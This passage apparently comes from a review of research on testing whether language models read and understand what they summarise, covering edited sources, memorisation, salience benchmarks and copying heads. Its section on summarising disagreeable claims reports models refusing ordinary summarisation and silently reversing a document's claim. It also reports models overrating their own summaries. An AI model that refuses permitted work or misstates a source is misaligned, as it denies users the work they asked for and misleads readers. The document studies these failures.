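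GPT-4's summaries reflected 76.5% of the changes in programs with a single function, but only 17.3% in the most complicated programs, in which several processes run at once. Where in the program the change came made no clear difference. On 50 programs written by people, most of them short, Khatib and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a much newer model:

| Type of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
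| A value, such as 1 becoming 2 | 58% | 92% |
| A comparison or calculation | 44% | 88% |
| A statement removed, repeated or moved | 46% | 76% |
| All changes | 49.3% | 85.3% |

Some summaries didn't report the change but were accurate for both versions, because they were too general to mention the altered detail. The percentages therefore understate how often the models were right. The wallet example is more serious because GPT-4 made a false statement about the program it was given.

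When GPT-5.2's summary reflected the change, it also described the change as a mistake more than 48% of the time, using words such as "bug" or "should be". Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model may succeed by noticing departures from familiar patterns rather than by reasoning deeply about the program. But a model has to read the code to notice a departure, so this still counts against pure recall. A harder test would use changes that make a program do something unusual but sensible, so that a model could not detect them from familiar patterns alone.

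A newly written summary may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the edit. Karkehabadi and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the summary fixed and changing only the source. Let $\ell(S\mid X)$ be the average log-probability per token that a model gives to summary $S$ after reading source $X$, and let $X'$ be the source with one fact replaced. Their measure is

$$\Delta=\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X').$$

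Suppose a summary states that the Harwick repairs would cost £2 million. If changing the figure in the item to £3 million lowers the average from −0.5 to −0.8, $\Delta$ is 0.3. $\Delta$ should be near zero for a summary that doesn't mention the cost.

The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a particular fact and the other left it out. With four small models, $\Delta$ ranked the two summaries correctly 71% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging over several replacement facts raised this to between 76% and 83%. Using replacements meant for other facts gave results close to guessing, so the measure responds to the right part of the source.

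However, it also responds to wording. Subtracting the effect of rewording the fact lowered accuracy with a single replacement to between 59% and 62%. A tester who changes a fact therefore also needs a version that only rewords it, because rewording alone causes some of the reaction.

### Sources that contradict what a model learned

Nothing in a model's training contradicts a source about an invented council with £2 million to spare. But when a source gives the wrong century for a famous battle, the model has two answers available, one from the source and one from parametric memory. A faithful summary should give the source's answer.

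*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier studies whose results had looked contradictory. In one, models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time, and in the other they followed the document about 96% of the time. The difference seems to come from the documents, because the first study changed only a name in each passage, while the second used fluent passages written to support the new answer. If "Paris" is replaced with "Oslo" in a passage that goes on to describe the Seine, the rest of the passage is evidence that "Oslo" is wrong. A model that answers "Paris" may therefore be using more of the passage than one that answers "Oslo".

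Jeripity Venkata then put 450 factual questions to newer models, each preceded by one sentence asserting a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%, and the rates were lower for well-known facts. The experiment used questions rather than summaries, but it suggests that a tester shouldn't ask a model what it knows about a topic just before asking for a summary.

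Putting data into sentences is closer to summarising. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to state the facts in a sentence or two. Some lists were true, and in others the researchers had swapped in the wrong people, places or dates. The average faithfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.49 for true lists and 4.44 for false ones. But in one error, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the correct year, without mentioning the change.

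The size of the effect depended on the model used for scoring. Kimi K3, which agreed fairly well with human raters, produced the difference of 0.05. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed with them less well, produced a difference more than three times as large. Kochelka and colleagues warn that a judge can have the same bias that a study is trying to measure. A judge that has also learned that the battle took place in 1620 might fail to detect the substitution or even score it favourably.

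The effect of altering the source also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that agreed with what they had learned in training, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction was the planet's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party. Contradiction made hardly any difference when the task was to extract a sentence. When the models had to answer from the passage by rewording or inferring, contradiction made all of them do worse, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its training.

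Copying can therefore keep a summary faithful to the source when the source contradicts what the model learned in training. But a model can also report an altered fact correctly just by copying it, so the statements that depend on that fact remain the better test of comprehension.

### When a model corrects or refuses its source

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested summaries directly. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each document presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large research project. The documents in a pair had the same structure and style, but one made a claim that models accept and the other made the opposite claim. The topics included medicine, mathematics, social prejudice and politics. The researchers asked each model for a one-sentence summary, and another model judged whether the summary reported the claim as written.

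Every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully reporting about 99% of the claims it agreed with but only 66.7% of those it disagreed with. Within several model families, larger models had larger gaps. On political and other disputed questions, where the models had no firm belief, they faithfully reported at least 86.6% of the claims.

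These percentages combine very different behaviours, including refusing to summarise a document and silently reversing its claim. On the claims most likely to conflict with safety training, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Refusals are inconvenient but don't mislead the reader. The open model Tulu 3 70B silently reversed 46.9% of these claims, which would leave a reader believing the opposite of what the document stated.

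Tulu's developers have released versions from different stages of its training, and comparing them helps to explain the reversals. After training on example answers, Tulu reported 90.9% of these claims faithfully and reversed 6.2%. After further training on preferences between pairs of answers, it reported only 36.3% faithfully. It probably learned not to repeat certain claims, since it is unlikely to have lost the ability to understand a short document between the two stages. In a separate experiment, the researchers rebuilt the preference data so that faithful summaries of disagreeable documents counted as the better answers, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

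The definition of faithfulness was also strict. If a document stated that a study had "confirmed" something, a summary that began "the document claims" counted as a failure, though many editors would prefer that wording. Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation and counted 37% to 46% of each model's summaries as unfaithful, but most of those failures were hedges like this one. The models reversed a claim without saying so only twice in 4,592 responses, so such reversals may be rare outside documents designed to provoke them.

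Some models did worse when asked to reason first. Claude then reported only 10.3% of the disagreeable claims faithfully, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. It failed to do what the user asked, but the suspicion was reasonable because the researchers had made the documents up. An edit that looks fake tests whether a model notices fakes, and is weak evidence of how it would summarise an ordinary article.

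An instruction to report only what the document states helped most models, with a median gain of 8.8 points, but it made five of fifteen worse. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate note that the claim was false, which the researchers counted as faithful. The instruction prohibited such notes, and the model's summaries became less faithful.

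If a summary corrects an altered fact, the model may have read the source and disagreed with it, or it may have recognised the topic and written what is usually said. To find out which, testers can ask the model afterwards what the source said. If it quotes the source's version and explains that this looked like an error, it had read the passage. Testers can mostly avoid the problem by changing facts the model has no beliefs about, such as how much money Harwick's council has.

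### Reading a book or remembering it

Withholding the source shows how well a model can summarise a text from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 famous books, from the *Iliad* to *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five plot summaries of every book from its title and author alone, and five more from the full text. For the second set, the researchers left the title and author out of the request and told the models not to use prior knowledge.

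They then compared each of the five remembered summaries with each of the five written from the text, for 25 comparisons per book. A judge, again one of the two models, gave 1 point if the remembered summary was more complete, −1 if the other was, and 0 for a tie. A book's total could range from −25 to 25.

Summaries written from the full text usually won, and many books scored below −20. But when Gemini wrote the summaries, *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25, so the versions written from memory won nearly every comparison. When GPT-4.1 wrote the summaries, the same two books scored between −3 and −25. Summaries from memory also won in most configurations for *Ulysses* and in some for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest of the books at close to half a million words.

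These exceptions probably reflect how the models handle long or unusual texts more than how well they remember them. Gemini tended to summarise chapter by chapter, and some of its summaries of *The Divine Comedy*, which has many short parts, were incomplete. Fu and colleagues suggest that *Ulysses* was hard because its story is nonlinear, and that the models lost track of the middle of *Monte Cristo*.

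The judging leaves room for doubt. The judges chose the more complete of the two summaries without seeing the book, so an invented scene could have counted in a summary's favour. The remembered summary also always came first in the prompt, and models used as judges can favour an answer because of its position. The researchers read some of the summaries of the four exceptional books and generally agreed with the verdicts, which makes it less likely that the exceptions are artefacts.

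Even if a model summarises a work clearly better with the full text than without it, that doesn't show that it relied on the text alone. Telling a model to ignore what it knows about *Hamlet* doesn't remove the knowledge, and the characters' names are enough to identify the play. One test would be to rewrite the last act so that Laertes survives. If the model's summary still said that he died, the model would be drawing on its memory of the play, however good its summary of the original had seemed.

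### Texts that a model can't have seen

Famous books are poor test material because a model's training data probably contain the text and many summaries, study guides and essays about it. The model could repeat a good conclusion from these sources without having worked it out itself. Well-known news stories and research papers have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The simplest solution is to use a text that nobody has published, or that appeared after the model's training ended. For texts that might have leaked, a tester can look for signs of memory. The researchers behind *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, ran five checks on every story with each of the six models they tested:

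- identify the work from its first 300 words
- fill in a character's name that has been removed from a 50-word passage
- continue a 60-word extract with the exact words that follow
- predict the ending from the title and an outline of the opening situation
- say whether it knows the story from its title, author and place of publication

The researchers kept a story only if no model showed evidence of having seen it. A correct answer wasn't always evidence, since any model can guess a common name or a conventional ending, so they reviewed each suspicious result by hand. A model is unlikely to remember a story in detail if the story passes these checks, but it may still have seen it.

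When a tester has to use published texts, disguising them can help. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) used a model to replace the citations in passages from court rulings with invented ones, which changed about 10% of the typical prompt. The models being tested then had to choose the correct statement of what an earlier case had decided. If they had relied on remembering case names, their answers should have changed, but 88% stayed the same. The other 12% might have changed because of memory or chance, and only a second run on the original passages could separate the two. The facts of each case were also left unchanged, so a model could still have recognised an unusual case.

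Even a new text can be predictable, as the Harwick headline illustrates, so a tester should give the most weight to statements that never appear in the headline-only summaries.

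## Testing whether the model picks out what matters and grasps the whole

A summary can be faithful in every sentence and still omit the main point. For example, in 2024 Gerben Wierda found that ChatGPT's summary of a paper left out its main proposal, which took up about a quarter of the text. In *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*, Wierda distinguished summarising a text from shortening it, and argued that ChatGPT only shortens.

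The case shows that a fluent summary can miss the point of a paper, and someone who read only the summary would probably not notice. It involves one paper and a model from 2024, so it can't establish how often this happens, and the cause is unclear. ChatGPT may not have recognised that the proposal mattered, or it may have neglected that part of the text because of its position. To find out, a tester could move the proposal to the front and request a new summary, or ask ChatGPT directly what the paper proposes. A correct answer to that question would suggest that ChatGPT could read the proposal but had not selected it for the summary.

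Salience is how important a piece of information is to the text as a whole. Measuring how well models judge salience requires many texts and a standard for what matters in each.

### Which chapters a summary covers

For novels, one available standard is the plot summary on Wikipedia. *Attention Flows* collected 150 out-of-copyright novels, averaging 32 chapters each, and had nine models summarise them. Every sentence in the human and model summaries was then matched to the chapters it describes. A sentence could match several chapters or none. Counting the matches shows how much of a summary covers each part of a book.

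The matching itself is difficult. Two experts did it by hand for four novels, and the researchers scored various programs against the experts' matches. Two simple programs, one of which compared vocabulary, scored 22 and 25 out of 100, while language models scored 70 to 88. The researchers used a fairly cheap model that scored 80, so their results contain a fair number of wrong matches.

Each model summarised every novel four times. Two prompts contained the full text, and two contained only the title and author. One prompt in each pair also included Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries.

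| | Wikipedia | Models with the full text | Models with only the title and author | GPT 5.4, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters that no sentence describes | 22% | 27% | 42% | 17% |
| Sentences that match no chapter | 9% | 5–7% | 23–24% | 6% |
| Chapters described per sentence | 1.95 | 2.64–2.87 | 2.64–2.85 | 2.67 |
| Average position in the book (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.54 | 0.56–0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

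GPT 5.4 was the only model to skip fewer chapters than Wikipedia's editors, even though it wrote half of its summaries from memory. Its summaries were about a fifth longer than Wikipedia's, which makes it easier to cover more chapters. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 Scout wrote even longer summaries and skipped 35% of chapters.

Skipping fewer chapters isn't necessarily better, though. A list with one sentence for each chapter would skip none but show no judgement about which chapters matter. The number of chapters per sentence is ambiguous too. A sentence that covers three chapters may connect related events, which takes some grasp of the plot, or it may be vague. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model whose summaries averaged nine sentences, had the highest figure, 4.48, so vagueness seems more likely there.

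Given only the title, the models skipped far more chapters, and nearly a quarter of their sentences matched nothing in the book. Smaller models in particular invented more. Having the full text therefore improved the summaries, even though these books are old and well known. Fu and colleagues compared summaries written from memory with summaries written from the text, and their results suggested the same for most famous books.

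### The pull of the ending

Wikipedia's summaries covered the books fairly evenly, with slightly more space given to the second half. Most of the models' summaries gave the second half even more space, and GPT 5.4's had a visible spike in coverage of the last part of the novel. The average difference was small, as a shift from 0.54 to 0.57 is about one chapter in a novel of 32.

When the models had only a book's title, their summaries leaned towards the ending no more than Wikipedia's did. The lean became stronger when the models received the book, and larger models tended to show it more. This suggests that the lean comes from the position of the words in the prompt rather than a judgement that endings are important, which should also have affected summaries written from memory. The prompt asked for a summary of "the above story", so the last chapter came right before the request.

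Models are known to make poor use of material far from either end of a long prompt, a weakness called "lost in the middle", and this may contribute. Some models, including Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also gave extra space to the opening. When Cao and colleagues tested older models on financial reports, the bias was mainly towards the beginning. The direction may depend on the model, the kind of text or the position of the request. One could test the effect of position by putting the request before the book as well as after it and seeing whether the emphasis moves.

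The researchers also examined the attention weights of one small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, while it summarised four novels. For each sentence of the summary, they measured how much attention each chapter received and compared this with the chapters the sentence described. The correlation between the two was 0.32. For 63% of the sentences, the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described, which is well above chance.

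The average hides large differences between books. Depending on the prompt, the most-attended chapter was a match 86% or 95% of the time for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, but only 25% or 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51. The researchers suggest that the model has trouble directing its attention in longer texts, and that this may contribute to poor summaries. That is plausible, but they averaged the weights over eight layers, which could hide a few components that reliably find the right chapter. The result also concerns only one small model and doesn't explain why summaries favour endings.

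### When a model's emphasis differs from Wikipedia's

A model may understand a book even if its summary emphasises different parts than a human summary does. Wikipedia's summaries have many authors, who can each add scenes that others left out, so their coverage may be more even than any single reader's. A reader might reasonably give the last two chapters of a detective novel, which reveal the murderer, as much space as the ten before them. The study also had only one human summary of each book, so it can't show how much two careful readers would differ. Zeweniuk and colleagues' comparison of human and model conclusions had the same limitation.

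Matching chapters doesn't show whether a summary chose the right events within them, either. A model could give each chapter the same space as Wikipedia does, but describe the dinner in chapter 12 and omit the murder that follows. So the measure is better at detecting a bias towards part of a text than at judging whether a summary is good. That bias is a fault in selection to the extent that it depends on a passage's position, since an event's closeness to the request doesn't make it more important.

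### What a model drops when space runs short

Another way to find out what a model treats as important is to ask it for shorter and shorter summaries. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for summaries of 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. They assumed that a model drops the least important information first. The models summarised clinical trial abstracts, sections of computational linguistics and astrophysics papers, and meeting transcripts.

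To track which information the summaries kept, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions that most texts of a given kind answer, such as what condition a trial treated. A smaller model answered each question from the source and split its answer into separate claims. A question's score for a summary is the share of these claims that the summary supports.

For the Harwick item, the answer to "Why is the pool closed?" might consist of two claims, that the roof is cracked and that the council can't pay for the repair. The summary "Harwick's pool stays shut because the council lacks money" supports only the second claim, so it scores 0.5. The model treats a question as salient if the question's score stays high in very short summaries.

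The models' choices of what to include looked sensible. Even the ten-word summaries of clinical trials tended to convey what the study was about and what condition it treated, while the study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The choices were also fairly consistent when a model summarised the same text five times, with agreement on which claims to include of roughly 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

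The researchers report an even higher figure for the ranking of the questions, an average correlation of 0.98 between runs. But a baseline that selected content at random scored 0.92. Some questions have short answers, or answers that recur throughout a text, so almost any summary will answer them. The agreement on individual claims is therefore better evidence that the models have stable priorities.

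A model's priorities may be stable but still wrong. Eighteen experts, including physicians and astrophysicists, rated how important each question was. Their ratings correlated with the content of the models' summaries at 0.35 for the closest model and 0.25 for GPT-4o. The random baseline reached 0.22, which makes it look as if the models hardly selected at all.

That conclusion would be too harsh. The comparison used the 200-word summaries, and the trial abstracts averaged only 290 words, so the models could keep most of an abstract without having to choose. The experts also disagreed with each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 on average for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.26 for computational linguistics and 0.16 for astrophysics. Experts in those last two fields agreed too little for a model to match them closely.

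One difference that does look like a fault is the low priority the models' summaries gave to a trial's statistical results. All three physicians rated the importance of these results 5 out of 5 and described them as the main outcome that doctors look for. In the models' summaries, the importance of the results came to 2.5 when converted to the same scale. A doctor who read a short summary might learn what a trial had studied but not whether its result was significant. The models received a generic request, so they may have written for a general reader. Trienes and colleagues recommend telling a model what to prioritise. If that fixes the omission, the cause was the lack of a stated purpose rather than a misreading of the abstract.

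### True and false claims about new novels

Readers disagree about what matters in a text, which is a problem for tests of salience. Questions about the text avoid this problem if they have definite answers and a model can't answer them by finding one sentence.

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) built such a test, NoCha, in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. They recruited people who had read recent novels, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024, whose plots models were unlikely to have learned in training. The readers wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differed in one respect. In one pair about *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that a character called Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that Nusis can. Nusis fails because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning.

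A model receives the whole novel and one claim, and has to judge whether the claim is true. It judges the other claim separately and scores only if it gets both right. Someone who tossed a coin for each claim would score $\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=25\%$ on average.

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%, and every open model scored below 25%. GPT-4o's separate results for true and false claims imply that it judged both claims correctly in 344 of 617 pairs and both incorrectly in only 15. In the other 258 pairs (42%), it gave the same verdict on two claims that contradict each other. A test with single claims would have hidden much of this, because GPT-4o judged 77% of individual claims correctly. Counted the same way, human readers were right on about 97% of a sample of 152 claims.

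For 121 of the pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book someone would need to read to check the claims. The closed models averaged 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6% when a longer passage was needed, and 41.6% when the claim depended on the book as a whole. These models did much better at finding an unrelated sentence planted in a long document. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored 100% on a basic version of that test and 40.2% on NoCha.

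A model can fail on a long book for reasons other than failing to connect its parts. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about single stories from collections, first with only the relevant story and then with the entire book. In the worst case, Claude 3 Opus's score fell by 44.5 points with the whole collection, although the claims and the evidence were the same. Evidently, it could make some inferences from the story alone that it couldn't make when other stories surrounded the evidence.

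The models also had to explain their verdicts, and three of the researchers checked the explanations for books they had read. When the verdict was correct, the explanation was still wrong 22% of the time for GPT-4o, 17% for Claude 3 Opus and 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude 3 Opus correctly judged that one character had admitted to having the same dream as another, but it placed the conversation after a rescue that happens much later in the book. A tester who looked only at the verdicts would overestimate how well these models had followed the plots, although some of the wrong explanations may be poor accounts of sound judgements.

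### Scores since 2024

All of these models are now old. The highest NoCha score reported in *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) is 67.4%, by OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that led the ranking in February 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 would presumably do much better.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from mid-2025 or earlier on 1,124 open questions about 103 novels, many of them longer than those in NoCha. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% correctly with the full book and did about equally well on shorter and longer novels. GPT-4.1 answered 72.1% correctly. Without the books, no model got more than 11.7% right, partly because the researchers had removed every question that any of four leading models could answer from memory.

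It is less clear how many of these questions require a grasp of the whole book. When Du and colleagues gave models only the three short passages most similar to the question, the models still answered about half of the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.1% with three passages and 79.6% with the full text, so reading more did help it on a substantial minority of questions. NoCha is harder to pass with fragments. GPT-4o scored 28.2%, barely above guessing, when it received five excerpts instead of the novel.

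The two tests also differ in who wrote the questions. A model wrote SagaScale's from Wikipedia pages and related passages of the books, while human readers wrote most of NoCha's claims. Pham and colleagues had models write pairs of claims from chapter outlines, and Qwen 2.5 7B judged 51% of those pairs correctly, compared with 24% of NoCha's. The researchers suggest that human readers ask about details that outlines leave out. High scores on model-written questions may therefore exaggerate how closely a model has followed a book.

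Small models still have trouble with long books. In *Beyond Linear Context* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 with reasoning switched off correctly answered between 46% and 54% of questions about long novels, depending on how the researchers supplied the text. It scored highest when they organised the evidence into a graph that a program could search for relevant passages.

### Asking the author

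Someone who writes a story knows which details matter and what readers should infer from them. In *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), nine experienced writers submitted 25 stories that had never appeared online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, and each writer rated the summaries of their own work from 1 to 4.

| Summaries given the top rating | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 70B |
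|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the important plot points | 56% | 39% | 12% |
| Faithful to the story | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Coherent | 60% | 59% | 32% |
| Interprets themes correctly | 56% | 43% | 20% |

The models generally didn't copy long passages, and the density of GPT-4's summaries was 1.33, below the 2.07 of Zhang and colleagues' freelance writers. But the models did reuse distinctive phrases from the stories without quotation marks, which some of the stories' writers thought bordered on plagiarism. Fewer than half of GPT-4's summaries were fully faithful. The models' mistakes were often failures to infer something the story only implied. One narrator on a mountain says "The cold settled into me". The writer meant that the narrator died, but according to the summary, the narrator decided to stay at the summit. Claude also left out that a narrator who desperately needed money was in debt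 because of a medical crisis, and without that detail a reader wouldn't understand the character's behaviour.

All three models struggled with unreliable narrators. One narrator claims to want a small, normal life and says that a woman he has met, who loves travelling, is just like him. GPT-4 wrote that the two shared a desire for a simple life. It combined two statements from different parts of the story, as comprehension requires, but took both at face value.

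Other results are more favourable to the models. GPT-4 and Claude did as well on longer stories as on shorter ones, though no story exceeded 10,000 tokens. They also scored slightly higher on the seven stories with flashbacks than on those told in order, so they weren't just following the sequence of the text. One writer said a summary "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". GPT-4 explained that another story's references to invasive hippos in Colombia paralleled a couple who left chaos wherever they went. It couldn't have recalled this from a study guide, because none had been published, or produced it by rewording the story's sentences one by one. This is some of the best evidence that even early models could sometimes grasp a whole text.

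The praise is somewhat too generous, since the writers marked an average of 1.22 unsupported interpretations even in summaries they had given the top rating for interpretation. On the other hand, authors are demanding judges of subtext because they know what they meant. Some human readers would probably also have missed the death on the mountain, and the study had no human summaries for comparison. With only 25 stories, the small differences between types of story could be due to chance.

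### When summaries and answers disagree

A summary and a set of answers test different abilities, so it is useful to collect both from the same model. For the Harwick item, a tester could have the model write a summary, then ask it the same questions in two new conversations, giving it only the item in one and only its summary in the other. The conversations need to be separate because a model that could see both texts might take an answer from either. The questions should cover what the summary states and what it leaves out.

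Suppose the model summarises the item as "Three Harwick sports clubs have lost half their members, and the school has cancelled its gala." This is accurate but omits the closed pool. If the model has the item and is asked why the clubs shrank, it might answer that the town's only pool had closed and the council could not afford to repair it. In that case, it can follow the story but failed to select the cause for its summary. Asking for the causes of the decline or specifying the intended reader might be enough to fix this. If the model has only the summary, it should answer that the text doesn't give a reason, and any mention of a closed pool would be a guess.

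A good summary with wrong answers is more worrying than a poor summary with right ones. The model may have copied or reworded the right sentences without working out what follows from them, which would be potemkin understanding. This is easier when an article states its main point in the first paragraph, as many do. For a famous book, the summary could also come from memory. The tester should treat any conclusion in the summary as unchecked. Asking for a better summary wouldn't help, since the first was already good.

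If both the summary and the answers are poor, the tester can repeat the questions with only the relevant part of the source. If the model then answers correctly, as Claude 3 Opus often did with single stories, its trouble is with the length of the full source. If it still fails, it probably can't make the inference at all.

Correct answers are also limited evidence that a model can pick out what matters, because the question already points to it. "What does the paper propose?" implies that there is a proposal and that it matters, whereas a model asked for a summary has to work out both. One could instead ask the model which points are most important and compare its answer with its summary. Trienes and colleagues did something similar and found that models' ratings of importance matched the content of their summaries only moderately, with correlations from 0.12 for OLMo, a small model, to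 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the experts' ratings (0.53) than its summaries were (0.25). It may therefore be better at identifying what experts want than its summaries show, although the weaknesses of the 200-word comparison apply here too.

A model's rating of its own summary is a poor substitute for these checks. GPT-4 gave the top mark for faithfulness to 64% of its summaries of the unpublished stories, while the writers gave it to 44%. Claude gave that mark to 85% of all the summaries it judged, while the writers gave it to 27%. Specific questions about the text are more useful because a person who has read it can check the answers.

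## Looking inside the model at how it copies

Two models that write the same summary of the Harwick item, and respond the same way to altered versions of it, may still work differently inside. Researchers who have a model's parameters can look for such differences by ablation, which is disabling one component and checking which abilities disappear. If disabling a component stops a model from copying but not from translating, the two abilities must depend on at least partly different components.

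Observing a model gives weaker evidence than intervening in it. An attention weight shows which earlier tokens a component drew on, but not whether this affected the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how this problem led researchers to move from visualising attention to disabling heads. A small model's attention to each chapter while summarising novels is therefore only suggestive evidence. Disabling a single head can mislead too, because networks contain many redundant heads that can take over. The head may contribute to an ability even if disabling it changes nothing.

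### How an induction head copies

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each with many attention heads. The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose a model splits "Harwick" into two tokens and has read this far:

> Har | wick | closed | its | pool | . | Har

It then predicts the next token as follows:

1. When the model processed the first "wick", a head in an earlier layer added a record of the previous token. That position now holds the information "wick, preceded by Har".
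2. At the second "Har", an induction head in a later layer searches for positions preceded by "Har" and finds "wick".
3. The induction head puts most of its attention on that position and brings the token forward.
4. This raises the probability of "wick", so the model probably writes it.

The model can then repeat the same steps to find "closed" after "wick", and so on through the sentence. This simplest form of copying requires no information about what Harwick is, and it works just as well on a meaningless string.

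Such a mechanism seems less able to translate "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", because the two differ in both their tokens and their number of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They compare the two kinds of head to two routes people are thought to use when reading, one through letters and sounds and the other directly to meaning. A patient with damage to the first route read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

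### Finding the two kinds of head

Feucht and colleagues studied four base models (models without instruction tuning): Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They compared each model's behaviour on two prompts to find the concept heads.

The clean prompt might contain a list of random tokens followed by "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same list appears again, followed by "w". A model that continues the pattern should predict "ax". In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so there is no earlier "waxwing" to copy.

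The researchers recorded one head's output at the second "bar" in the clean prompt and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted one. They then checked whether "ax" became more probable. The token that directly follows "bar" is "w", so a head that copies one token at a time should carry only "w" at this point. A head that also raises the probability of "ax" may be carrying the whole word. If $c_2$ is the second token of a word or name $c$, and $C$ is the set of 1,024 names that the researchers used, the concept-copying score of a head $h$ is

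$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big[P(c_2\mid \text{corrupted prompt, with the clean output of } h)-P(c_2\mid\text{corrupted prompt})\Big].$$

For the token-copying score, they put random tokens in place of the name and measured the effect on the very next token instead.

A head with a high concept score might just be copying several tokens ahead, whatever they are. To test this, the researchers measured the effect on the token after next when the tokens were random. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for names, which suggests that the heads copy meaningful units.

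However, each head had a tiny effect. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7B scored 0.0011, roughly ten times as much as the next-strongest head, which means it raised the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but they are weak evidence of what the heads do in normal use.

The two kinds of head also tend to attend to different places. Suppose a model splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to copy the word, its token heads attend to "window", the next token to be copied. Its concept heads attend to "ane", presumably because the model can represent the meaning of the whole word only after processing the last piece. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation between a head's copying score and the matching attention pattern was 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying, and some heads attended to both places.

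### What happens when each kind stops working

The researchers then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind, by replacing their outputs with their average outputs on ordinary text. The models had to complete the second of two parallel lists. Depending on the task, the second list repeated the ten items of the first, translated them, or gave their synonyms or antonyms. These were the results for Llama-2-7B:

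| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translate words into English | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copy nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |

The last row matters most for judging a summary. A model can copy an ordinary English word using either token heads or concept heads, so it can still copy the word when one kind is disabled. Concept heads can't copy nonsense because it has no meaning to carry, and token heads can't translate because a translation has no matching tokens to copy.

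The separation was less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling concept heads also made nonsense copying worse. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling token heads harmed translation. Feucht and colleagues are not sure why, but note that Pythia was trained on less than a sixth as much text as the others, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated.

Another experiment gives better evidence that concept heads carry meaning. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. If the Spanish word meant "child", for example, it wrote the Chinese word for "child". The heads had supplied the meaning, while other parts of the network determined the language.

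### A model that paraphrases when it should copy

Feucht and colleagues also gave the models a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* to copy. The narrator has reread his comments on a poet's lines and caught himself "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb". The intact Llama-2-7B copied the sentence exactly. With 32 of its 1,024 heads disabled, all token heads, the model wrote that the narrator had caught himself "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". It also changed "in many cases" to "many times" and left out that the rereading had been a pleasure.

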